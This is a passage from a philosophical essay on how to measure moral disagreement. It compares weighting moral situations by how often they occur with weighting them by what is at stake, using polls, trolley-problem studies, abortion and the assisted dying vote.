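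People also rank harms differently. Gert's example is a country choosing between speed limits of 100, 110 and 120 km/h, where a lower limit saves lives but takes a little freedom from millions of drivers. If each extra 10 km/h caused 10,000 more deaths a year, he thinks all informed, impartial people would choose the lowest limit. If it caused ten, some would accept the deaths and others would not, because they regard life as infinitely precious. The same question can therefore go from agreed to contested as the number of deaths falls, which is another reason to expect a continuum.

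Beliefs about human nature and society matter because Gert's test for breaking a rule depends on what would happen if everyone knew that such violations were allowed. Suppose doctors could lie to dying patients to spare them distress. One person expects patients to stop believing anything a doctor tells them, and another expects them to be grateful. Their predictions are hard to test. Gert suspects that people who are optimistic about human nature also tend to value freedom more highly, so this source of disagreement may not be separate from differences in how people rank harms.

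Finally, people may interpret a rule differently. Gert asks whether wearing a wig or make-up counts as deceiving, and whether dressing in a way that one knows will upset people breaks the rule against causing pain. Gert adds that these disputes rest on the other three sources of disagreement. For example, whether someone calls it killing to stop feeding a patient may depend on how she ranks death against suffering.

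The four sources explain some of the poll results better than others. The disputes over abortion and animal testing are about who is protected. The dispute over assisted suicide depends on how people rank harms and how they predict others will behave, since Gert thinks legalising it would spare some people suffering and put pressure on others to die sooner than they wish. But nine of Gallup's 20 behaviours concern sex, marriage or having children, and most of the disputes over these are hard to trace to any of the four sources. Gert says homosexuality and contraception are not moral matters at all. As a description of actual people, this leaves out homosexuality, the subject on which the 25 countries differ most, with 5% condemning it in Germany and 96% in Nigeria.

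Religion is a candidate for a fifth source of disagreement, but people who share a religion can hold very different views in different countries. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of Christians in Spain and 7% in Sweden called abortion unacceptable. Among Muslims, the figure was 93% in Indonesia and about a third in Israel. People seem to take many of their views on these subjects from the society around them as well as from their faith.

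### Contested practices in daily life

Disputed crimes such as bestiality may be rare, but many people decide every week whether to drink alcohol or use contraceptives, and polls show disagreement about both. Between 54% and 56% of adults in Turkey, Kenya and Nigeria call drinking alcohol unacceptable, as do about 40% in Argentina, Mexico and South Africa. Almost no one in Sweden objects to using contraceptives, but 48% of adults in India and 47% in Nigeria do.

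Each of Gert's sources of disagreement also has everyday examples, over which people can regularly differ even when they agree that cruelty and lying are wrong. Whether to eat meat depends on how far one thinks morality protects animals, although the answer may be contested only in some populations. Whether to smack a child who has run into the road depends on how one ranks pain now against safety later, and on what one thinks smacking does to children. Some countries forbid it and others leave it to parents. Whether to tell a friend that her dreadful haircut suits her depends on what counts as deceiving, and on whether sparing her feelings is a good enough reason to do it.

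Giving to strangers is the most far-reaching case because of an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. He says that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. Almost everyone accepts this when a child is drowning in a shallow pond and the rescue would only ruin a pair of shoes. But a charity could use the price of the shoes to protect a child far away, and Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference. If he is right, buying everyday things we don't need, such as new shoes or a second coffee, is a moral situation.

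Gert would class such giving as an ideal. He points out that nobody can help everybody, and that if we punished people for failing to follow the ideals, nearly all of us would be liable to punishment nearly all the time. Singer can grant both points and still say that people do wrong when they buy the shoes, even though it would be foolish to punish them.

However, an argument that a practice is wrong doesn't make the practice contested. Most people who hear Singer's argument go on buying coffee, and few condemn their friends for doing the same. Judging by behaviour, or by what the public says about coffee, two randomly chosen people would probably very rarely disagree about whether buying it is wrong. The argument opens ordinary spending to dispute, and such spending would become contested if a substantial share of informed people accepted the conclusion.

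People also disagree about which questions are moral. Many would say that none of these choices, such as having lunch or buying shoes, feels like a moral question, and that is a reasonable description of how daily life feels. But in Australia, 33% of adults call gambling morally unacceptable, 25% call it acceptable and 43% say it is not a moral issue. The third who object presumably think the others have overlooked something. Leaving gambling out because the largest group doesn't see it as a moral issue would hide this dispute, just as leaving out contraception does.

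The reply is stronger if we want to predict quarrels. Someone who has never thought of gambling as a moral matter won't defend it with much passion, and may give it up without resentment if a friend objects. Two people who differ over whether gambling is a moral matter are less likely to fall out than two with opposite convictions about abortion. But their policies still differ, because they gamble differently or one of them doesn't gamble at all.

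### Shared orderings and different rates

Some cases are contested because researchers designed them to be. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors see a driverless car about to crash and choose which of two groups it should spare. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

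Visitors disagreed considerably even where they had a strong overall preference. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so they must have spared the young about three-quarters of the time in dilemmas that set one against the other. Two visitors facing the same young-versus-old dilemma would differ in up to 38% of cases.

The researchers sorted countries into three groups, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and strongest in the Southern group, which includes Latin America and France. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. But the researchers put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries, so a preference on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they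 differ a lot. Distinct groups can therefore emerge even if the absolute differences are small.

Visitors had to save one group or the other in each dilemma, so they could not answer that age should be ignored. Afterwards they could say how much each factor mattered to them, but the paper does not analyse those answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this type of dilemma produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally, and report studies with a revised format that challenge whether people have that wish. For example, if half of the visitors always saved the young, and the other half ignored age and saved them half the time, the young would survive in 75% of cases, which would look like a widely shared preference even though half of the visitors had none. However, an option described as treating everyone equally might attract people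 because it sounds fair, so the revised format is not necessarily more accurate.

The same website also presented older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) compared 70,000 visitors' answers to three versions. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the trolley. On average, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

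This regularity is striking, but it describes countries rather than individuals. With average shares like these, 51% of people could accept all three sacrifices and 19% could reject all three. Only the remaining 30% would have to distinguish between the cases to produce the order. Two people picked at random are most likely to disagree about Footbridge, whatever the order is.

The rates also varied, with Americans much more willing to sacrifice the one than Chinese or Japanese participants were. Across the 23 countries with data, willingness in Switch correlated at .67 with relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. The researchers think this is because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which harms them where new friends are hard to find. If they are right, some of the difference could be in what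 people are willing to say rather than in what they think, though the researchers think social pressure may change people's attitudes too. The participants were volunteers, and among the 20,000 or so who described themselves, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. Young men who enjoy online dilemmas may be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

### When familiar considerations come apart

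The trolley cases are awkward because they separate saving lives from not attacking anybody, which usually go together. This suggests that, more generally, past agreement may not predict future agreement.

Two qualities that usually go together can diverge at the extremes. Tall people tend to be heavy, but the tallest person in a city is probably not the heaviest. Suppose Mira approves of whatever makes people happier, while Jon approves of whatever the people affected would consent to. Both condemn theft and broken promises and admire a neighbour who sits with the sick, so they could agree for thirty years without noticing that their standards differ. If someone then invented a drug that would make everybody permanently content, and proposed adding it to the water although most people didn't want it, Mira would be in favour and Jon would be appalled.

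A simple model shows how large the change can be. Give every situation one score for happiness and one for consent, each following a bell curve centred on zero, and suppose that Mira and Jon approve when their own score is positive. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the chance that their verdicts differ is

arccos(r) / π

If one person judges by happiness and another by consent, how often they differ depends on the correlation (r) between the two. In familiar life r might be 0.99, and they would differ in 4.5% of situations. In a new kind of situation where happiness and consent are unrelated, r is 0 and they would differ half the time, even though neither has changed their standard. Their past agreement was evidence about the situations they had met, and it couldn't show which standard each was using.

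The strongest reply is that hardly anybody judges by a single standard. Mira probably cares about consent too, and Jon about happiness. If each gives their favourite consideration only twice the weight of the other, then in the model they differ on 1.5% of familiar situations and about 20% of new ones. That is a large increase, but far from the collapse in agreement that the first version predicts. People also compare new cases with old ones and talk about them, which can bring their verdicts closer.

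The polls give the reply some support. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether to clone a human being, yet cloning humans has been among the behaviours Americans condemn most widely since Gallup began asking in the early 2000s. Republicans and Democrats agree about it. Americans are much more divided over embryonic stem cells, another fairly new subject.

But mixing the two standards doesn't help when they are exactly opposed. If every gain in happiness came with an equal loss of consent, Mira and Jon would disagree every time, even if they weighted the two only slightly differently. A thousand more cases of returned wallets would not reveal that difference, because happiness and consent both favour giving a wallet back.

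## Weighting situations by how often they occur

Frequency weighting sets the weight of each kind of situation in the formula for average disagreement, D, to its share of all the moral situations that arise. If Mira and Jon deal with a thousand lost wallets in the same way and then disagree about one drug, frequency weighting gives the obvious summary that they agree 99.9% of the time.

### Occurrences, deciders and people affected

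"How often" could refer to how many times a situation occurs, how many people ever face it or how many people it affects. Lying and abortion in the United States show how much the choice matters. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, and the average was 1.65. Clinicians provided about 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *Guttmacher Releases Full-Year 2025 Abortion Incidence and Travel Data* (2026). With roughly 260 million adults in the country, that makes about 140,000 lies for every abortion. (Strictly, we should count every occasion when someone was tempted to lie or considered an abortion, whatever they then did, but nobody has those figures.)

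The gap shrinks if we count the people who face each situation in their lifetime. Nearly everyone tells a lie at some point. If one woman in four has an abortion, that is one adult in eight, so lying gets only eight times the weight of abortion. If we count people affected, and include the man involved in each pregnancy, the ratio is about four to one. A researcher who thinks a foetus is a person would also count the foetus, so the weight given to the abortion dispute would depend on which side the researcher takes.

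Another drawback of counting the people who face a situation is that the result depends on the period. In the survey, 40% of people had told a lie in the past day, but over a year the figure would presumably be close to 100%. Over a lifetime, a situation people face every day can get the same weight as one they face twice.

Counting occurrences avoids these problems, but it lets a few people dominate the result. About 60% of respondents reported no lies at all, while 53 people told half of the lies. If those 53 mostly lie to customers, lying to customers weighs heavily even though most people never do it. Levine, Docan-Morgan and Serota (2021), in *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, followed 632 people for 91 days and also found that a few prolific liars told most of the lies, so the pattern isn't just due to some people having a bad day. A researcher who wanted every person to count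 equally could pick a person at random and then pick one of her situations. Still, counting occurrences fits Gert's wording best.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose the people in a town face 1,000 moral decisions. On 990 of them, such as whether to keep a promise to a friend, pairwise disagreement is 1%, which means that about 99.5% of people would choose the same way. The other 10 are contested, and people split evenly, so pairwise disagreement is 50%. Average disagreement is

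D = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149

Two people drawn at random would therefore agree on 98.5% of the decisions. Across all 1,000, we would expect them to disagree on 9.9 ordinary decisions and 5 contested ones, so the contested 1% of decisions would account for about a third of all disagreements.

The next table varies the contested share and leaves everything else the same.

| Contested share of decisions | D | Share of disagreements that are over contested decisions |
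|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1.0% | 5% |
| **1%** | 1.5% | 34% |
| **2%** | 2.0% | 51% |
| **5%** | 3.5% | 72% |
| **10%** | 5.9% | 85% |
| **20%** | 10.8% | 93% |

Each extra percentage point of contested decisions adds about half a point to D, the rate at which two people disagree. If a tenth of all decisions are contested, two people still agree 94% of the time, so a low D doesn't show that contested decisions are a tiny minority.

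D is more sensitive to the ordinary decisions because there are so many of them. Raising pairwise disagreement on them from 1% to 2% has the same effect as tripling the number of contested decisions. The 1% is an assumption. The figure of about 50% for lost wallets suggests that it may be much too low for behaviour.

The example also bears on Gert's complaint that disputes get nearly all the discussion. A contested decision in the example is 50 times as likely to divide two people as an ordinary one. If people discussed moral matters only when they disagreed, they would be 50 times as likely to discuss a contested decision as an ordinary one. Their discussions would greatly overrepresent contested situations, as Gert says, but would still accurately reflect how often disagreements arise in each kind of situation.

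### What recommends a plain count

Frequency weighting describes how people get on from day to day. If two randomly matched flatmates faced 20 moral decisions a day that concerned them both, a D of 1.49% would mean they disagreed about twice a week. They would differ over something ordinary roughly every five days and over something contested roughly every ten.

Real flatmates probably disagree less than this, since people tend to live with people they get on with. A disagreement also leads to a clash only if somebody notices it. The average can hide large differences between pairs. If the contested decision is always the same one, such as whether to cook meat, half of all pairs will disagree about it every five days and the other half never will. D is the same whether disagreements are concentrated in this way or spread evenly across pairs, so it predicts the number of clashes in a whole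 town much better than the number in one flat.

Frequency weighting is also attractive because it needs no theory of what matters morally. Someone who regards abortion as the gravest issue of the age and someone who regards it as a private medical decision can count abortions and get the same number. They still have to agree on some moral questions, namely which situations belong on the list and when doing nothing counts as a decision. But they don't have to agree on how important each situation is, which people with different moral views may never do.

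### Where one decision ends and the next begins

Counting decisions is harder than counting wallets. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* describes a 2007 study in which Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people how many decisions they made at a typical meal about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat, and multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day. This time the average was 226.7, almost 16 times as many. (Wansink has since had 18 articles retracted, though not this one.)

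A difference like that could greatly change the result for the thousand decisions. Suppose all ten contested decisions are about eating meat, and we split each into 16 parts but leave the other 990 alone. Now 160 of the 1,150 decisions are contested, and D rises from 1.5% to 7.8%, although nobody in the town has changed what they think or eat.

A defender of frequency weighting can answer that the mistake was to split only some of the decisions. D depends on proportions, so it would stay at 1.5% if we divided every decision into 16 parts and people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole. Most of the parts also don't belong on a list of moral situations. People dispute whether one may eat meat, but hardly anyone thinks where one eats it is a moral question.

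The figure of 226.7 is doubtful in any case. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, attribute the gap to how the questions were asked, since people give higher totals when they estimate the parts of something separately. They recommend defining decisions as concrete choices, such as the one between salad and pasta. A moral version might count a new decision whenever someone has a new opportunity to act differently and something to gain by doing so.

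This works for lunch but less well for conduct that continues over time. A man who underpays his cleaner for ten years might have made one decision, or one every payday, or one every time he saw her. The length of the unit may even affect what people record as they go along. Serota and colleagues mention two diary studies in which participants noted their lies on a handheld device. Participants reported 0.59 lies a day when the researchers defined an interaction as lasting ten minutes, and 0.90 when they defined it as lasting five. Each study had only 25 participants, so the difference could be due to chance. Claassen and colleagues say that existing theories of decision-making give limited guidance on which unit to use. The safest course is to calculate D with several units and see whether it changes much.

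### Votes, laws and diets

Some decisions are rare because each one settles many later ones. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) discusses strategies people use to avoid deciding case by case. One is to adopt a rule, such as never eating meat or never lying, which settles almost all later cases in advance. Another is to adopt a presumption, such as not parking illegally unless circumstances really require it, which leaves only the exceptions to think about.

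Sunstein says that firm rules suit people who face many similar decisions. When a contested question comes up often, people therefore have more reason to settle it with a firm rule, which leaves fewer decisions about it to count. A question could divide a whole population and still hardly appear in a count of decisions, because everyone had already made up their mind.

Laws also settle questions for other people. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons voted on a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales have a doctor's help to end their lives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026), members voted according to conscience and rejected the bill by 286 to 270, although an almost identical one had passed by 23 votes the year before. Pairwise disagreement was 0.50, and the result would have been reversed if nine of the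 members who voted against the bill had changed sides. The vote counts as one occurrence, or 556 if we count each member's vote, and both numbers are tiny compared with the number of white lies people in England told that day.

The law can also hide disagreement by making people act alike. Doctors in England who refuse to help a patient die are all obeying the same law, even if half of them think it is wrong. Neighbouring places with different laws can then look internally united but opposed to each other. The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying* reports that Scotland's lawmakers also rejected assisted dying in 2026, while those of Jersey and the Isle of Man have approved it, subject to royal assent.

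The defender's best reply is to count every occasion that a rule governs. A vegetarian's rule applies at every lunch, so every lunch can count, whether or not she thinks about it. Suppose people appear to agree on 100 of the 990 ordinary decisions only because they are following a rule on which they would split evenly. Moving those 100 to the contested group brings it to 110 decisions and raises D from 1.5% to 6.4%. Counted this way, a rule that governs a large part of life has a large weight, even if the person decided on it only once.

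This works well for diets, where we can estimate how many lunches a person will eat. It's harder for laws, because the number of decisions that follow a vote can depend on its result. When it does, we can't weight the vote by those decisions until we know the result. Under the rejected bill, two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve each application, so passing it would have created several new decisions for every patient who applied. Rejecting it left some patients to decide whether to travel to a country such as Switzerland.

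### Practices that nobody questions

Institutions affect how often contested situations arise and whether people notice there is anything to contest. In a society that accepts slavery, owners might buy, sell and give orders to slaves thousands of times a day without any free person objecting. A frequency-weighted survey of free people would count all of this as agreement. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that the Romans congratulated themselves on giving up human sacrifice while still owning slaves. He thinks many people who did terrible things sincerely believed they were acting well, though he says this is mostly his own impression of history.

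Part of the problem is whom the researcher asks. If a third of the population is enslaved and objects to slavery, and everyone else accepts it, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 0 among free people and 0.44 in the whole population. A defender of frequency weighting can fairly say that a survey without the slaves has sampled the wrong population. But a broader survey doesn't help if the victims have come to accept their position, or if nobody can ask them, as with animals.

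The defender can also say that D measures agreement and was never meant to show that people are right. If nearly everyone in a society accepts slavery, a low D accurately describes that society, however bad its morals. Gert could add that slave-owners are not impartial, so their agreement isn't evidence of what impartial people would think. Both points are correct, but they limit what we can conclude from a low D today.

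Williams argues that our society is probably making some grave mistake without knowing it. If we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that our prisons or our treatment of the world's poor are not gravely wrong, the chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The 95% is only an illustration, and the argument works only if there are moral facts to be wrong about, which many relativists deny.

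Most of Williams's examples, such as abortion and how much to tax the rich, are already in dispute, so they would show up as disagreement in a survey. The slaughter of about a hundred million pigs a year in the United States mostly would not, since nearly all American adults accept eating meat. Williams also mentions mistakes on issues that nobody has raised yet, which would look the same in a survey as things people agree about for good reasons.

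### What frequency can settle

Frequency weighting is the right choice for predicting how often people in a given society will differ under its present laws and habits. It also suits Gert's claim, if he means that people agree on most of the occasions when someone could act well or badly. But it doesn't measure how significant the disagreements are, which is the relativist's concern. We also can't use today's frequencies to work out how people would divide under different institutions, or whether what they agree on is right. Two members of parliament on opposite sides of the assisted dying vote might well agree on 985 of the next 1,000 moral decisions they face, but the vote that divides them affects whether a patient with six months to live can legally get help to die.

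## Weighting situations by what is at stake

Stakes weighting counts each situation in proportion to the difference in value between the better and the worse outcome that the person could bring about. A surgeon's decision about whether to admit that she has been drinking may therefore count far more than a waiter's decision about whether to admit that he forgot the bread. A vote that affects every dying patient in a country could outweigh all the other moral decisions a member of parliament makes that year.

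To calculate average disagreement, D, we weight each kind of situation by the number of times it occurs multiplied by its stakes, scaled so that the weights add to 1. D is then the share of the total stakes that lies, on average, in decisions where two people picked at random would choose differently.

We should measure a decision's stakes by the difference between the best and worst options, leaving out any the person has no reason to take. Otherwise, parking would count as a life-or-death decision, because the driver could drive into a bus queue. We should also account for the probability of each outcome. If a glance at a phone while driving has one chance in a million of killing someone, a million such glances carry the same stakes as one certain death. Common small risks can therefore have a large total weight, even though none of the decisions seems important at the time.

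### Numbers and permanence as substitutes

Value is hard to measure, so people who have to rank harms often use features that are easier to check. Under the UN Human Rights Council's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, what a company has to do depends partly on how severely it affects people. Severity means "scale, scope and irremediable character", or roughly how grave the harm is, how many people suffer it and whether anyone can put it right.

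The number of people affected and the permanence of the harm are only partial measures of what is at stake. A traffic jam that delays 10,000 people by a minute affects many more people than a murder but is far less serious, and eating the last biscuit is irreversible but trivial. Both features matter only in combination with how bad the harm is for each person, which is hard to measure.

One advantage of measuring stakes by permanence is that people with opposite moral views can often agree about it. Both sides of the abortion debate accept that neither an abortion nor a birth can be reversed. But they disagree about how many people are affected, because they disagree about whether the foetus is one of them.

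### The thousand decisions again

In the town with 1,000 decisions, pairwise disagreement was 1% on the 990 ordinary decisions and 50% on the 10 contested ones. If each contested decision counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one,

D = (990 × 0.01 + 10 × 100 × 0.50) / (990 + 10 × 100) ≈ 0.256

The table gives the results for other weights.

| Weight of each contested decision | Contested share of all stakes | D |
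|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 1.5% |
| **10** | 9% | 5.5% |
| **100** | 50% | 25.6% |
| **1,000** | 91% | 45.6% |

If a contested decision matters 100 times as much as an ordinary one, people disagree over a quarter of what is at stake, even though they agree on 98.5% of decisions.

Many grave decisions are uncontested, but these figures include only contested ones. Almost everyone would agree that a builder shouldn't leave the steel out of a balcony to save money, and that a driver who has knocked down a cyclist shouldn't drive on to avoid punishment. Suppose the town also faces five decisions like these, each with a weight of 1,000 and pairwise disagreement of 0.1%, which means that about one person in 2,000 would choose differently from the rest. If contested decisions keep their weight of 100, D falls from 25.6% to 7.4%, because the five extra decisions make up more than two-thirds of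 the total weight. They would make almost no difference in a plain count.

The fall is this large because the agreed cases are ten times as grave as the contested ones. If both have a weight of 1,000, D is 31.4%. If contested decisions matter no more than ordinary ones, D is 0.3%, which is lower than the 1.5% we get by counting decisions. In general,

D (weighted by stakes) = D (plain count) + Cov(k, d) / k̄

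where k is the stakes of a decision, k̄ is the average stakes and d is pairwise disagreement. The covariance, Cov(k, d), is positive if people tend to disagree more about graver decisions and negative if they disagree less. Stakes weighting raises measured disagreement in the first case and lowers it in the second.

It isn't clear whether higher stakes usually bring people closer to agreement. In the three-country wallet experiment, pairwise disagreement fell from 0.50 for wallets without money to 0.40 for those with $94. Gert expects people to agree on speed limits too once thousands of lives depend on the choice. But in both examples the added stakes favour one answer. In the debate over assisted dying, each side fears a different harm, and making both harms greater would not obviously bring the two sides together.

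### Stakes that depend on the answer

The most serious objection to weighting situations by their stakes is that people who disagree about what to do often disagree about the stakes too. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because the weight depends only on the size of the difference between two outcomes, regardless of which is better. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying, for example, can agree that the law matters a great deal.

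Disputes about whom morality protects are harder to deal with. Suppose all ten contested decisions in the town are about whether to have an abortion. A resident who thinks a foetus has the same moral standing as an adult might give each one 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary decision. She would calculate that D is 45.6% and conclude that the town is deeply divided. A resident who thinks an early abortion is morally like contraception might give each one ordinary weight. He would get 1.5% from the same people's answers and conclude that they agree about nearly everything.

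We would have to decide who is right about abortion before we could choose between their figures. That would break the condition, adapted earlier from Conee and Feldman, that a rule for counting should not rely on the judgments it is supposed to measure.

The gap is equally large with real numbers. The World Health Organization's *Abortion* (2025) estimates that there are around 73 million induced abortions a year. Blackshaw and Rodger's *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion* (2019) gives a figure of about 56 million for deaths after birth in 2016. If every abortion is the death of a person, abortion causes more deaths than everything that kills people after birth combined. If foetuses have no moral standing, their deaths add nothing to what is at stake, though the woman's interests still count.

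Animals raise the same problem. If a pig's death matters a hundredth as much as a person's, slaughtering the hundred million pigs killed each year in the United States matters as much as a million human deaths. If it doesn't matter at all, little is at stake when someone buys sausages. But counting animals would not necessarily make Americans look more divided. Since 96% of them accept eating meat, giving farming a very large weight would pull D toward 0.08, whatever they thought about other situations.

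Agreeing on who has moral standing doesn't settle the stakes either. Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, argued that if embryos have the same standing as adults, their natural deaths are one of the greatest problems of our time, and we must do almost everything we can to prevent them. He takes this as a reason to reject the premise. Blackshaw and Rodger defend it. They accept for the sake of argument that 63% of embryos die before birth, and leave out the third of losses in which an embryo may never have formed. The result is about 151 million deaths a year. (The true rate is very uncertain. With 40%, the lower end of another range they cite, the same calculation gives about 59 million.)

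But Blackshaw and Rodger point out that the main cause of these embryo deaths is chromosomal defects, which nobody can yet prevent. If no available choice would save an embryo, its death adds nothing to the stakes of any decision, however bad the death is. They also consider whether some deaths are worse for the one who dies, and whether killing is worse than letting die. Two people who both give embryos full moral standing could answer these questions differently and so assign different stakes to the same decision.

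### Letting each side set its own stakes

If everyone assigned their own stakes, we would have no common unit for combining them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss this problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give some weight to each. A theory may imply that the difference between two acts is twice the difference between two others. But multiplying all the numbers it assigns to acts by ten wouldn't change its implications, so those numbers can't be compared directly with another theory's. Economists have the same problem when they compare different people's preferences. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we can't tell from Alice's and Bob's preferences alone whether the difference between coffee and tea for her is twice the difference between beer and vodka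 for him.

A case where two theories agree might seem to give us a way to compare how much is at stake according to each. Utilitarians give a gain in wellbeing the same weight whoever receives it, while prioritarians give it more weight if the person is worse off. Both think that saving two people in identical positions is twice as good as saving one, so we could treat saving one person as equally important on both theories.

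Suppose a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years of life, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. The utilitarian counts the gain as 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian counts it as √25 − √16 = 1, so the exchange rate between the two theories is 9 to 1. For a 64-year-old, the gains are 73 − 64 = 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so the rate is about 16.5 to 1. The two theories agree that helping two people of the same age is twice as good as helping one, but the exchange rate depends on the age of the people we use to set it.

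Some moral views don't measure stakes, so there is nothing to convert. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics may be one of them, because it ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, without implying which gap is larger. If we used the ranks themselves, the step from a white lie to a broken promise might count as much as the step from assault to murder.

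#### Four ways to combine two views

Without an exchange rate, we can still rescale the views to give them equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option in each situation as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This doesn't help to measure agreement, because every view would assign the same stakes to every situation, except where it was indifferent between the options, and we would be back to counting decisions. Sepielli similarly objected that the rule doesn't allow a situation to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), he also called the rule arbitrary.

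Rescaling each view once, over the whole list of situations, preserves the differences in stakes between situations. But we have to choose which quantity to make equal across views. Suppose half the town gives each of the ten abortion decisions 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary decision, and the other half gives all 1,000 decisions the same weight. The table shows D for different ways of rescaling the two sets of stakes before averaging them.

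| Made equal for the two halves of the town | D |
|---|---|
| **Stakes of an ordinary decision** | 41.9% |
| **Total stakes** | 23.5% |
| **Variance** | 5.9% |
| **Largest stakes** | 2.0% |

Variance measures how spread out a view's values are. In yes/no decisions, only the difference between the two options matters, so giving two views equal variance means that their squared stakes add up to the same total.

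MacAskill and colleagues favour this method. A view that is indifferent between all options has no influence on a decision, so they measure a view's influence by how far its values are from all being equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so views with equal variance have equal influence.

They also show what can go wrong if we equalise the largest difference instead. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is that ten billion people live in agony. She gives a 1% chance to a view on which every act is either permitted or absolutely forbidden, and lying is forbidden. If the worst act is equally bad on both views, a lie on the second is as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if a lie would save her family.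 The half of the town that treats all decisions alike benefits in the same way, because all its decisions get the largest possible stakes.

Equalising the variance avoids this, but the resulting 5.9% doesn't measure how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues intend the method for theories that can't be compared, where there is no fact about which has the higher stakes. In the example, an abortion counts as about 11 ordinary decisions. People who believe abortion kills a person will say that the method reduces an enormous wrong to a moderate one to give their neighbours an equal say.

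People can also exaggerate what is at stake. A survey respondent who wanted the town to look divided could assign nearly all her stakes to the most disputed case. MacAskill and colleagues note that tactical voting is no problem when the "voters" are theories, because a theory's ranking can't be hidden.

### Views with enormous stakes

If we don't rescale people's stakes, a few people can determine the result. Suppose one resident in 1,000 believes that whistling on a Sunday damns souls, and gives the decision whether to whistle a billion times the weight of an ordinary one. Everyone else gives it a weight of 1, so its average weight is about a million. If the town's other 1,000 decisions have a weight of 1 each, whistling almost entirely determines D. Since 99.9% of residents agree that whistling is fine, D falls from 1.5% to 0.2%, and the town looks more united because a few residents hold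 an extreme view.

If whistling is infinitely wrong on one view and missing church is infinitely wrong on another, both weights are infinite and D is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a similar worry, that improbable considerations with very high stakes could dominate an individual's decisions. MacAskill and colleagues think nobody has fully solved this problem, which also arises when people are uncertain about facts, such as when they see a small chance that an infinitely good heaven exists. They suggest treating absolute prohibitions as ranking options without measuring how much better one is than another. We could also cap anyone's stakes, but a person who sincerely believes that souls are in danger would say that any cap assumes she is wrong.

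Even familiar moral theories can imply enormous stakes. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. If we treat the two as assigning equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view dominates almost every decision about population in a world of billions. If we instead treat their stakes as equal in a world with vastly more people than ours, the average view dominates.

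### Only the stakes that everyone accepts

Another remedy is to count a harm only if all sides accept that it is one. For example, everyone thinks it is bad when a woman dies after an abortion. WHO reports fewer than one death per 100,000 safe abortions, compared with more than 200 per 100,000 in regions where unsafe abortions are common. Both sides of the debate can therefore agree that a woman's life may depend on how her abortion is done.

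But leaving out the death of the foetus gives the same weights as assuming that the foetus has no moral standing. People who believe it has standing would say that the method is not neutral. More generally, the method leaves out any victim whom some people don't recognise. In a slave-owning society where the owners saw nothing bad in their slaves' suffering, that suffering would have no weight.

### Reporting more than one result

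We can avoid choosing between the views by reporting D for several sets of weights. For the town with the ten abortion decisions, the result would be a range from 1.5% to 45.6%. Reporting this range is honest, but it doesn't answer how much people agree. The width also depends on which views we include, and including enough extreme ones would make the range too wide to be useful.

It may be more helpful to report a threshold. In the original example, D stays below 10% as long as a contested decision counts for less than about 22 ordinary ones. If we include the five grave cases that people agree on, a contested decision can count for up to about 146 ordinary ones. Readers can compare the threshold with their own view of the stakes without anyone having to decide which view is correct. But this works best when only one weight is in dispute. If people also disagree about how much animals and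 assisted dying matter, there is a different threshold for each combination of the other weights.

### How far rough agreement goes

A defender of stakes weighting might say that these difficulties affect only a few subjects and people agree well enough about grave harms for most purposes. Almost everyone agrees that a death is worse than a broken arm, and that a broken arm is worse than a late library book. Without a theory of moral standing, a hospital manager can often use such comparisons to decide which mistakes to prevent first, and an engineer can often use them to decide which actions an AI system should need permission for.

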